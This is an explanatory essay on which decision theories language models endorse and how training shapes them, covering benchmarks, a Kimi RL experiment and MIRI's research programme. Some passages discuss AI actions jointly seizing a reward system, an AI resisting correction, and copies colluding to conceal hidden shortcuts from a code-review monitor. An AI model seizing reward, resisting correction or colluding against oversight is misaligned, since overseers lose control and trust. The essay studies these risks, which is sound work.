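It is hard to tell whether the same mechanism produced two AI systems' choices, but easy to ask the systems what they would choose. Nobody writes a decision theory into a language model, so its answers come from its training. The leading models nearly always say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and two of the strongest name FDT as the correct theory. These answers seem to support step 4 of the argument about AI, which uses the ideal theory to predict what capable systems will do. But models may not act on the theory they name, and in 2026 a short course of training made one model much more likely to favour CDT.

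### DTBench

The main test is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. In total, 407 questions have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked them all. The other 130 measure attitudes on matters that decision theorists dispute, such as whether to take one box. A model could do well on the first part whatever answers it gives on the second, just as a philosopher who rejects EDT can say exactly what it recommends.

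In their first results, published in December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with more correct answers leaned further towards EDT. Models that scored higher on general tests of ability were also more likely to take one box.

The best models now answer nearly all of the questions correctly. In August, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. If a model like Fable 5 favours one theory over another, we can no longer attribute this to confusion about what the theories recommend.

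Stronger models have also kept moving away from CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), a research note on LessWrong, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT all 100 times they were asked which decision theory is correct, though Fable often added that it favours the wider family of theories that FDT belongs to.

DTBench can't detect a preference for FDT, because it scores each attitude answer only as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. FDT and EDT agree in many of the standard cases, so a model that favours FDT will often appear to favour EDT. The 2024 finding that capable models lean towards EDT might therefore partly reflect a preference for FDT.

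A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, gives another reason for caution. It tested 15 leading models on 64 problems, generated by varying the story, the payoffs and the type of problem, and collected 5,760 answers. On average, the models favored EDT 84% of the time, but they answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly and only 48.7% of those about CDT. They may therefore prefer EDT partly because they don't understand CDT well.

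### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Other people have simply asked models what they would do. In an informal survey in June 2025, every model took one box. Another, in early 2026, asked each model for its "personal" answer and its confidence. All seven models took one box: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Choosing one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't show which theory the models follow, since EDT and FDT both recommend it. The smoking lesion problem can distinguish the two theories, because an agent that goes by correlations alone should avoid smoking, while FDT recommends smoking.

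When given this problem in the 2026 survey, six of the same seven models said they would smoke, all with very high confidence except Kimi. Some of the six mentioned FDT. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. One-boxing and smoking fits FDT, but it also fits EDT if the craving already gives the agent all the evidence that smoking would. We need another case to distinguish this version of EDT from FDT, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues people from the desert only if he expects them to pay later.

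| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Hitchhiker, once in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke | Don't pay |
| EDT, simple version | One box | Don't smoke | Don't pay |
| EDT, if the agent has already noticed the craving | One box | Smoke | Don't pay |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | Pay |

The survey didn't include the hitchhiker. It was also very small, and each model answered all the questions in one conversation, so its earlier answers could have influenced the later ones.

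The survey's most revealing question was whether the models would still take one box if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. So even under EDT, two-boxing is better unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

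DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to two boxes, and Kimi switched too. Grok got about the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which no theory in the table supports. It seems to have been repeating a familiar conclusion more than applying a theory. Claude also kept to one box, but it assumed a predictor reliable enough to make one box worth $1,001 against $1,000 for two, so its answer was consistent.

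### Why reward can favour CDT

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. There are mathematical reasons to expect this second stage to favour CDT in some situations.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied simple learners that estimate the reward each action brings, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. They proved that if such a learner explores enough and its behaviour settles down, its final policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each action the policy uses is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. CDT agents look for the same thing, since they hold the prediction fixed and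 choose the best response to it.

Suppose the learner takes one box 99% of the time and tries both boxes 1% of the time. The predictor knows these odds but not what the learner will do in a given round, so she fills the opaque box at random in 99% of rounds. Taking one box then earns $990,000 on average, and taking both earns $991,000, so the learner shifts toward taking both. Once it does so 99% of the time, the box is full in only 1% of rounds. Taking one box now earns $10,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000, so the learner doesn't switch back, although it used to earn about 90 times as much.

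The result depends on the predictor responding to the learner's policy, not to its action in that round. If the predictor could also foresee the learner's experiments, the learner would get $1,000,000 whenever it took one box and $1,000 whenever it took both, so it would learn to take one. The theorem also doesn't cover learners whose behaviour never settles, and Bell and colleagues found problems where this happens.

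Developers train language models with different algorithms, but the same thing can happen. A commenter on the Kimi experiment gives a miniature Newcomb's problem in which the reward is

10p − x

where p is the model's probability of taking one box, and x is 1 if it takes one box this time and 0 if it takes both. Since x is 1 a fraction p of the time, the average reward is 10p − p = 9p. A model that always takes one box therefore gets 9, and one that always takes both gets 0. But standard methods compare several attempts by the same model. All of them have the same p, so the attempts that take both boxes always score 1 more. The training reinforces those attempts and p falls, along with the average reward.

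Another commenter thought that training must be broken if the reward goes down. Those who replied compared it to chess, where a model that trains against itself may not win more often, because its opponent improves too, but would beat its earlier self. In the same way, the two-boxing model does better than its predecessor would with the same boxes. This correctly describes the algorithm, but a developer who wanted the highest reward would still have picked the wrong one.

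These results concern behaviour during training. To predict what a model will do afterwards, we need to know what goals it learned. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen considers models whose goal is whatever training selected for, such as a high reward on the current task. In one of his examples, a model chooses each action only for that action's own reward. Suppose several such actions could together seize control of the reward system. The last action would control the reward for all of them, so the earlier ones would have to rely on it to reward them in return, as the driver has to rely on the hitchhiker to pay.

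Mallen writes that reinforcement learning in theory selects for CDT agents, which wouldn't pay, so the earlier actions would have no reason to help. But he doesn't put much trust in this argument, because the last action would lose almost nothing by paying and would therefore pay if it had even the slightest regard for the others. According to the write-up of the Kimi experiment, he has also argued that reward-seeking models are likely to behave as CDT recommends more generally.

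Whether present models seek reward is a separate question, which their success in training doesn't settle. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that earned rewards by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. A model that earns rewards by defecting against copies might learn CDT, or it might likewise learn something much narrower.

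### The Kimi experiment

The experiment in August 2026 tested how far such training generalises. The researchers took Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. These were the usual payoffs to the model:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating amounts to paying one point to give the copy two. In some versions, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 points instead of 2.

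None of the 32 prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory". In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and not mentioning a river counts as defecting. Each prompt described the other player as the same model reading the same text, and some added that the model's choice had no causal effect on the other's. Kimi still reliably recognised the situation.

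At each step of training, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made each answer more or less likely, depending on how far its score was above or below the average of all 16.

Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time and the group is large. Answers that cooperate score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, and answers that defect score 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The average over all answers is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. Cooperating scores 0.1 below that average and defecting scores 0.9 above it, so the training makes defection more common. The same happens at any other rate of cooperation, because defecting always scores 1 more. Kimi ends up defecting and scoring 0, although it would score 1 if it always cooperated.

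The training also reinforces the reasoning that Kimi writes before each answer. In the market stall problem, at the start of training, Kimi went back and forth at length and then held its price because its copy would reason the same way. After 70 steps, it still noticed that the other stall was a copy but argued that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did.

The researchers then asked Kimi about decision theory in the abstract. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before the training to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. On net, the training reversed about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

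Kimi hadn't just learned to defect in one kind of game, since only 3 of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were abstract, and 3 were about a stag hunt, in which cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too.

Its new opinions weren't very stable, though. The researchers asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Kimi never said yes before the training, but said yes 18 times afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour there, it never said yes, before or after the training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with most LessWrong users that cooperating is rational.

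The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect as easily as possible, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on problems so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in commercial models, and they think training a model directly for the attitudes a developer wants might easily override it.

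Several commenters who like FDT also doubted that defecting here was a mistake by FDT's standards. The prompts describe a game in which both players can gain, but the training compares each answer with the others in its group, so one answer can gain only if another loses. An agent that cared about this comparison rather than the game's points might defect whichever theory it followed. One commenter suggested telling Kimi how the scoring works and rerunning the experiment.

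The versions with a 10-point reward raise a further problem. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each can expect

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 10 = 9p − 8p²

This is highest when p is 9/16, or about 56%. If FDT lets an agent choose its own odds, it recommends defecting quite often in these versions too, so defection during training is weak evidence of CDT. The change in Kimi's answers to abstract questions is much better evidence, because those questions are about the theories themselves.

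### EDT can recommend defection too

Kimi's choice when playing against a copy of itself may not even distinguish EDT from CDT. Two copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently because the model picks its words partly at random, so they share only a probability of cooperating. A model that cooperates gets evidence about that probability, and the strength of the evidence depends on what the model already knows about itself.

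Let q_C be the chance that the copy cooperates given that the model does, and q_D the chance that the copy cooperates given that the model defects. With the usual payoffs, EDT gives these values:

Cooperate: q_C × 1 + (1 − q_C) × (−1) = 2q_C − 1

Defect: q_D × 2 + (1 − q_D) × 0 = 2q_D

So EDT recommends cooperating only if q_C is more than 0.5 higher than q_D.

| What the model believes about its own rate of cooperation | q_C | q_D | EDT recommends |
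|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0% or 100%, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | Defect |
| It is exactly 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Defect |

In the last case, the model has perhaps seen records of thousands of its own past choices. It learns nothing new about its copy from one more choice, so EDT and CDT lead to the same choice. An EDT agent could cooperate with its copies at first and stop once it had learned enough about itself. An FDT agent wouldn't have this problem if it treated the shared probability as the output of its decision function. Its expected payoff would then be p² − p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to p, so it would always cooperate.

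This also explains why the commenters disagreed about whether standard reinforcement learning produces CDT or EDT. One said it produces EDT agents that know their own odds of choosing each action too well for their choices to be evidence of anything. The others called the result CDT. Both descriptions predict the same choices during training, but they could predict different choices later, in a situation where the model knew less about itself.

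### Selecting agents instead of actions

The pressure towards CDT comes from comparing different actions by the same model. A method that compares different models can push the other way. In an evolution strategy, developers make many slightly altered versions of a model, score each one, and shift the model towards the versions that did well. If each version plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with the usual payoffs, a version that cooperates 95% of the time averages 0.95 points and one that cooperates 85% averages 0.85, so the method favours cooperation.

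One commenter thought this method could also teach a model to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker. The training program can run each version of the model to see whether it would pay, and rescue only those that would, so the training might produce behaviour that matches FDT rather than EDT.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, studied this sort of selection before anyone had tested it on language models. Topper simulated FDT competing directly against CDT and EDT. Topper also applied FDT to classical problems in game theory, where it performed well, and argued that we should adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility in practice.

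A simulation like this can help to show which theory would spread among agents that already follow one, but not whether training would produce such agents. Topper also assumes that a good decision function always returns the same output for the same problem, though that output may be a decision to toss a coin. Two runs of a language model can give different outputs for the same problem without either having decided to randomise, so the case for treating them as one decision-maker is weaker.

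Developers can also encourage cooperation by giving all the copies in a team the same reward. The researchers who trained Kimi think AI companies probably do this when they train a model to divide work among copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the team gets 2 points if both copies cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so each copy that cooperates adds a point to the shared reward. Even a CDT agent would then cooperate if it wanted the team's reward.

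Companies have a strong commercial reason to want this, since copies that sabotage each other do poor work. Commenters disagreed about what it would teach models about decision theory. One thought son-of-CDT would satisfy the commercial incentives. This is the procedure that a CDT agent would choose to rewrite itself into, and it cooperates where cooperation has a causal payoff. Another thought models would more likely move towards EDT or FDT, because the main arguments they have already read for cooperating with a copy come from those theories. The Kimi experiment gives the second view some support, since Kimi seems to have picked up the best-known argument for what its training rewarded.

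The grader's decision theory can also influence a model's choices. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents whose goal is a high score from an overseer, and showed that their behaviour depends on both their own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, an overseer who follows EDT and scores a choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the box will give one-boxing the higher score. An agent following CDT will then take one box, because doing so causes a better score. People or AI models that grade written answers could unintentionally pass on their views about decision theory in this way.

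### Reasoning, reading or reward?

One explanation for models' preference for FDT is that they reason well and FDT is correct. The correlation between ability and one-boxing fits this, and most of DTBench's questions are original, so models can't simply be repeating memorised answers. But knowing what each theory recommends is different from knowing which theory is right. After its training, Kimi still scored just under 90% on the questions that have correct answers, even though its attitudes had moved towards CDT. Expert opinion also counts against this explanation, since 73% of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey of philosophers favoured two-boxing.

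Models may instead have learned their views from their training data. In a 2013 survey of more than a thousand LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and the site has published a great deal about Newcomb's problem. Some of the models in the 2025 survey called the predictor "Omega", the usual name on LessWrong but a less common one among philosophers. But none of them mentioned FDT or UDT, the theories LessWrong is best known for. Academic writing on the subject also contains many defences of CDT, and it isn't obvious why LessWrong would have influenced the models more.

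Kimi's answers suggest that it connects decision theory with LessWrong. One DTBench question mentions the 2013 survey and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Before the training, Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time, and just over half of those answers included a hostile remark about LessWrong, such as that it is a "hive mind". After the training, it chose CDT 25.4% of the time. Its opinions of the theory and the forum seem to go together, as we would expect if it had learned about both from the same arguments.

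Reward is the only one of the three explanations tested by experiment, and the experiment moved a model towards CDT. Yet commercial models have moved away from CDT despite extensive reinforcement learning. A contributor to DTBench thinks this shows that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training. Alternatively, the companies' training may favour FDT, by design or by accident.

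Training text seems the most likely explanation for why models' views lean toward FDT, since it is hard to see why a model would arrive at the name "functional decision theory" by itself. Greater ability could then explain why stronger models apply those views more consistently. Researchers could check this by testing the same model on DTBench before and after reinforcement learning, or by training a model on text that leaves out LessWrong. If training text is the main cause, the agreement among today's models is poor evidence that capable agents in general converge on FDT, because these models were all trained on much the same text.

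### What models endorse and what they do

All of these surveys record what models say. In the Kimi experiment, rewarding a model for defecting changed its opinions about philosophy. There had been little reason to expect this, and one commenter said he wouldn't have predicted it. The result suggests that behaviour and stated views are connected, at least when the model explains its reasoning during training.

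This makes the views of the leading models puzzling. If reinforcement learning favours behaviour that fits CDT, and behaviour affects stated views, these models should be moving towards CDT. The same commenter suggested two explanations. Perhaps their training doesn't favour such behaviour, or perhaps Kimi's result doesn't apply to them and they have learned to act on one theory while professing another. There is no benchmark of behaviour in Newcomb-like problems that could settle which is right.

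Such a benchmark would be hard to build because a model may treat any short puzzle as a question about decision theory and give the answer it thinks is correct. Kimi recognised the prisoner's dilemma even in stories about fishing boats and haikus. Watching models during real work would be better. For example, two copies of a model could share a limited allowance for an online service, and each could finish its own job faster by using more than its share.

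Even then, a model could cooperate without following EDT or FDT. One commenter suggested that models might learn to look at a problem from their developer's perspective. They might also simply do what they expect a grader to like. Such a model would share the allowance fairly with a copy from the same company, but we could infer very little from that about how it would treat a similar model from a rival company. In that case, FDT might still recommend cooperating, while the developer might not want the model to cooperate.

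## Should the ideal theory guide AI research and design?

Developers built today's language models without a theory of ideal choice, and the models seem to have picked up most of their views on decision theory from text. If MIRI planned to find the correct theory and program it into a machine, that plan no longer fits how AI is built. But MIRI's researchers have given several reasons for studying decision theory, some of which don't depend on programming a theory into a machine.

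### What MIRI hoped to learn

Bensinger says MIRI studied decision theory to clear up confusions about good reasoning, not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He argues that until someone clears up these confusions, people who build a powerful AI won't be able to tell in advance which designs are promising or safe, or find the cause when something goes wrong.

Soares and Fallenstein went further, presenting decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. They complained that neither CDT nor EDT yields an ideal procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems". This wording suggests that they saw the ideal theory more as a design target than as a way to resolve confusion.

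Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different arguments for MIRI's wider programme, which also covers topics such as logical uncertainty:

- Incidental utility. The research does some good for AI safety, whether or not other research would do more.
- Deconfusion. Nobody can align advanced AI while they are still confused about what agents are, and even an inexact theory would help.
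- Precise specification. Researchers need a theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up.
- Prediction. Researchers need a theory exact enough to say roughly what any advanced AI will do, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

People often confuse precise specification with prediction. Precise specification requires a theory that fits one system, which the researchers can choose for its clarity, while prediction requires a theory that fits whatever companies build. Step 4 of the argument about AI relies on prediction, so it needs the more ambitious kind of theory. Deconfusion needs much less, and it is the closest of the four to Bensinger's account.

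### Rockets, probability and heat engines

MIRI's researchers often defend their work by comparing it to older sciences. Soares points out that designing a rocket doesn't look much like discovering that gravity follows an inverse square law, but rocket engineers have a much easier time if they know the law. Bensinger makes the comparison with probability theory. Evolution produced humans, who reason about probabilities, without the help of any theory of probability. He grants that engineers might manage the same by trial and error, but argues that they would do better if they knew what they were trying to build.

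The comparison with gravity would hold if AI systems obeyed the laws of decision theory whether or not anyone designed them to. A rocket falls according to Newton's law even if its builder has never heard of Newton. But an agent can follow CDT without breaking any such law, even though FDT's defenders think it should follow FDT.

Probability theory is a better comparison, because people and machines can violate it too. Engineers can use it because they agree on what counts as a mistake and have found approximations that computers can run. Decision theory has much the same agreement and approximations for ordinary choices, but not for Newcomb-like problems.

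The third comparison is with the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with no friction or waste. No engine running between a hot and a cold temperature can turn more than this share of its heat into work:

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

No heat engine running between 600 K and 300 K can be more than 50% efficient. A Carnot engine would reach that limit, and although nobody can build one, engineers can use the limit to judge how much a real engine could improve. An engine that reaches 45% has little left to gain, while one that reaches 20% has a lot. An ideal reasoner might serve as a similar benchmark for AI, which real systems would fall short of but get closer to as they improved.

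Researchers already use ideal agents like this for simpler purposes. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, defends using the ideal agent's performance as an upper bound to measure the value of a piece of information. For example, if an ideal agent would earn $70 on a task without a chart and $80 with it, then the chart adds at most $10 to what anyone could ideally earn. This works because the experimenter has fixed the odds and the payoffs, and everyone agrees on what it means to do well.

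FDT and CDT imply different limits in Newcomb's problem. A defender of FDT would say that the most anyone can expect is about $990,000, from taking one box. A defender of CDT would say that the limit depends on what is already in the box, and that everyone who takes one box falls $1,000 short of it. The Carnot comparison is therefore a good argument for using expected utility as a benchmark in ordinary choices, but it doesn't help in choosing between FDT and CDT.

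### Would the theory arrive in time, and would it apply?

Shah isn't sure that an ideal reasoner comparable to the Carnot engine exists. Even if it does, researchers would have to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody builds powerful AI by other means. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time researchers will have, and the more likely it is to come from messy deep learning that is hard to analyze with this sort of theory.

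He gave AlphaGo, which plays Go, and OpenAI Five, which plays a video game, as examples of systems that UDT and logical induction do little to explain. Another researcher replied that probability theory, game theory and even CDT strongly influenced how people built such systems. This is a good answer to the claim that abstract theory never matters, but those theories were decades old, and engineers had long since turned them into algorithms.

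Shah also argues that if nobody can build powerful AI without a theory of agency, neglecting the theory today does little harm, because powerful AI will have to wait for it. He worries about the case where people can build powerful AI without the theory and this ends in disaster. He thinks it plausible that people will need such a theory to align systems much more capable than humans, but he expects less capable systems to come first and hopes they can help with the theory.

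The AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief that some simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. People who hold this belief tend to find the idea of an ideal decision theory natural. Ngo is sceptical, and contrasts momentum in physics with fitness in biology. The momentum of any object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is real too, but no short formula gives the fitness of a beetle, because it depends on many details of the beetle and its surroundings. If rationality is like fitness, we could have a correct theory of ideal agents and still learn very little from it about a particular machine.

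A comment on *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo's page of short posts, describes a related gap. Some models of AI treat a system as a collection of simple habits, such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and others treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Neither kind explains what happens in between. Present language models seem to fall in that gap, since some of them calculate expected values correctly but still give the familiar answer. A theory of such intermediate systems would be more useful for predicting their behaviour than a theory of ideally rational agents.

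Daniel Dewey made the most detailed outside assessment of MIRI's programme in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why the programme was so important. In the version of the argument he found most convincing, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people will no longer be able to intervene. On this argument, designers without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones are likely to be catastrophic.

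Dewey agreed with a good deal of this, including that CDT is unsatisfying as a description of how an AI should decide. But he gave MIRI's programme, once mature, only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he took other research into account. He had found no case of a complete set of axioms helping anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. Few AI researchers strongly supported the programme, and academics who reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy were also mostly unenthusiastic. Dewey had more hope for training AI systems to reason as humans do, using examples and feedback from people.

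He doubted that decision theory would help anyone build a safe machine, but he thought more highly of it as philosophy. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant step forward, and he blamed philosophers' lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication.

Much of the hope Dewey did have for MIRI's programme came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. The success of language models has made this less likely. They are neural networks that learn from human writing and feedback, which is much closer to the approach he favoured. This should lower confidence in precise specification, because the leading companies aren't building agents from the ground up. It also makes prediction harder, because even the people who train these systems only partly understand their mechanisms.

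It weakens the argument from deconfusion less. People who train a language model are flying blind in Bensinger's sense, perhaps more so than programmers who write every line. But research helps them only if it clears up the confusions that matter for trained networks, and Dewey's complaint that nobody had used such a theory to fix a real system still seems fair.

In 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* mentions plans for projects unlike any the organisation had tried before, and cites its recent book and the surrounding publicity as one of the few guides to how they might go.

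Others still think the subject matters. In a recent forum discussion, one participant said that decision theory comes up in nearly every conversation they have about AI safety, and that people who rely on CDT make bad predictions about what many copies of an AI would do. They would have supported more work on decision theory 15 years ago, but they don't expect more thinking to produce quick breakthroughs now. Another replied that predicting which decision theory AIs will follow requires facts about the AIs and a basic grasp of the existing theories, not better theories. That seems right about prediction, since researchers didn't have to solve the problem of logical counterfactuals to learn something from the Kimi experiment about how models come to favour a theory.

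### Dai's more modest case

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, has never promised that decision theory would deliver a blueprint. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he gives four uses for it:

- It can teach us about the nature of rationality and of philosophy itself, including whether Ngo's realists are right.
- It can help people understand how AI could fail because of a flawed way of making decisions.
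- It can make progress on puzzles such as free will, logical uncertainty and coordination.
- It can put human rationality on firmer foundations.

Dai also says that decision theory research isn't meant to supply a correct theory for developers to program into a superintelligent AI or use as a training target. Nor is it meant to prove that some AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws. Nobody has a formal definition of such a flaw, and any definition might be flawed too. Researchers can only keep looking for flaws, and they may miss some however long they look.

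A commenter pointed out that several of these benefits could come from many other kinds of research. Dai agreed, and said he was only explaining why he stays interested in a problem he doesn't expect anyone to solve for good. He thinks decision theory is easier than most philosophical problems relevant to AI safety, because a good theory has to solve many puzzles at once, which makes progress easier to recognize. He admits that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against this view.

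Dai invented UDT, but his list gives little support to step 5 of the argument about AI. Developers still benefit from understanding how a theory fails, because whatever they build will make decisions somehow.

### Building in a theory

If a developer could choose which decision theory an AI follows, a well-defined version of FDT or UDT would have clear advantages. The AI would refuse retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer has a copy of the AI's original code, and it would cooperate with its copies without needing to arrange this beforehand.

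The obvious risk is that nobody can yet write the theory down. A less obvious risk is that reflective stability is an advantage only if the theory is right. If the developers made a mistake about which other computations depend on the AI's choice, a reflectively stable AI would see no reason to correct the mistake and might resist anyone who tried.

In 2018, Michael Cohen asked why an AI's decision theory mattered. He was more than 99% confident that things would go well if people built a superintelligent AI with the right goals and causal decision theory (CDT). He argued that the first such system could prevent any rival able to exploit it from being created. Yudkowsky thought CDT was unsuitable for an ambitious AI that would shape the whole future, but possibly good enough for the first powerful system. He thought that system should have a limited task and think only about things close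 to it in space, time and probability. It shouldn't be superintelligent in every domain or free to rewrite itself.

Even FDT's best-known defender didn't think the first powerful AI had to follow it, but he wanted developers to understand FDT. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust a programmer who understood the more complicated quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, and would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they could grasp. By the same reasoning, people who build a CDT agent should know what CDT gets wrong, so that they can keep the agent away from situations where CDT fails.

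Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, offers something in between. Barnett thinks CDT is right to consider only what an agent's choice causes, but wrong to ignore predictors and simulations. In policy-based causal decision theory, the agent supposes that it has a different policy, and works out what the policy would cause:

EU(f) = Σ P(o | do(policy = f)) × U(o)

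If a predictor studied the agent's policy, the policy caused her prediction, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also ignores some of what it has observed, which Barnett defends as a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances.

The theory appeals to developers mainly because it relies on ordinary causes, which people know how to investigate. But its advice depends on what a policy is and when it begins. If the policy is the AI's original source code, then it caused the prediction in retro blackmail, and the agent refuses to pay. If the policy begins only when the agent can first choose it, the prediction came earlier, and the agent pays. When different people independently write two programs that compute the same function, the theory also seems to recommend defecting, because neither policy causes the other, while FDT recommends cooperating.

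### Leaving the choice to the AI

Developers might avoid choosing a theory at all. Christiano proposes this in *Indirect decision theory*. The usual approach is to define how good each possible world is, and then work out which act leads to the best worlds. For that, somebody has to decide what it means to suppose an act, which is where CDT, EDT and FDT disagree. Christiano instead defines the value of an action directly:

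U′(a) = how good I would judge a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI picks the action with the highest expected U′, using its best guess about what the person would conclude after that reflection.

The proposal can have surprising consequences when the AI is unsure. Imagine that it faces Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and that c is its probability that reflection would favour one-boxing. If reflection favours one-boxing, it will judge one box better by $979,000. If it favours CDT, it will judge two boxes better by $1,000. Assuming that a dollar counts the same in both cases, the AI should take one box if

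c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

which is true whenever c is above about 0.1%. So an AI that was 99% sure that CDT was correct would still take one box, because so much more would be at stake if CDT were wrong.

Indirect decision theory also addresses the problem that self-improving agents may never agree on a theory. Its standard is what a person would think on reflection, so a bad starting theory has less influence on the result. One participant in the recent forum discussion suggested a more cautious version, in which the AI would avoid acting on any decision theory that humans might reject on reflection and would help them work out what they think.

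Christiano sees a difficulty with his proposal. Real AI systems are unlikely to score every possible action and pick the best one, and they also have to decide what to think about. If maximising the value of outcomes turns out to be a useful way to organise such a complicated system, his substitute might not work as well. He considers this difficulty the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker one than people often assume.

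Others doubt that anyone should trust an AI with the question. In 2012, Yudkowsky said he was sceptical of any plan to have a machine answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves. Philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they take too much computing. Anyone who had the procedure could probably work out the answer without much help.

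Dai takes the opposite view. He argues that understanding how people do philosophy may be easier than solving decision theory directly, just as looking for a good algorithm is easier than factoring a very large number by hand. He also suspects that small mistakes would matter less with this approach. People don't already use something close to the correct decision theory, but they may well have philosophical methods good enough to correct themselves over time.

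This reply is attractive, but nobody understands how to do philosophy well enough to teach it to a machine deliberately. Dai's main worry is that an AI would make subtler mistakes than settling on CDT, such as simulating a rival for so long that the rival has a reason to commit itself to a demand first. An AI could make such a mistake before it had finished reflecting, and might not be able to undo it. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, they will be powerful enough to get into these situations before they know how to handle them wisely.

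### Causal decision theory as a safety measure

Developers don't always want copies to cooperate, although cooperation has looked like an advantage so far. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion, roughly, as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and the developer could be the one harmed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some safety plans rely on one model to oversee another, and that collusion would undermine these plans. The review found no papers on multi-agent safety from AI companies.

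Imagine two copies of a model that check each other's code. Each has hidden a shortcut in its own work. A copy earns 1 point for reporting the other's shortcut and loses 3 if its own is reported by the other.

| | Copy stays silent | Copy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model stays silent | 0 | −3 |
| Model reports | 1 | −2 |

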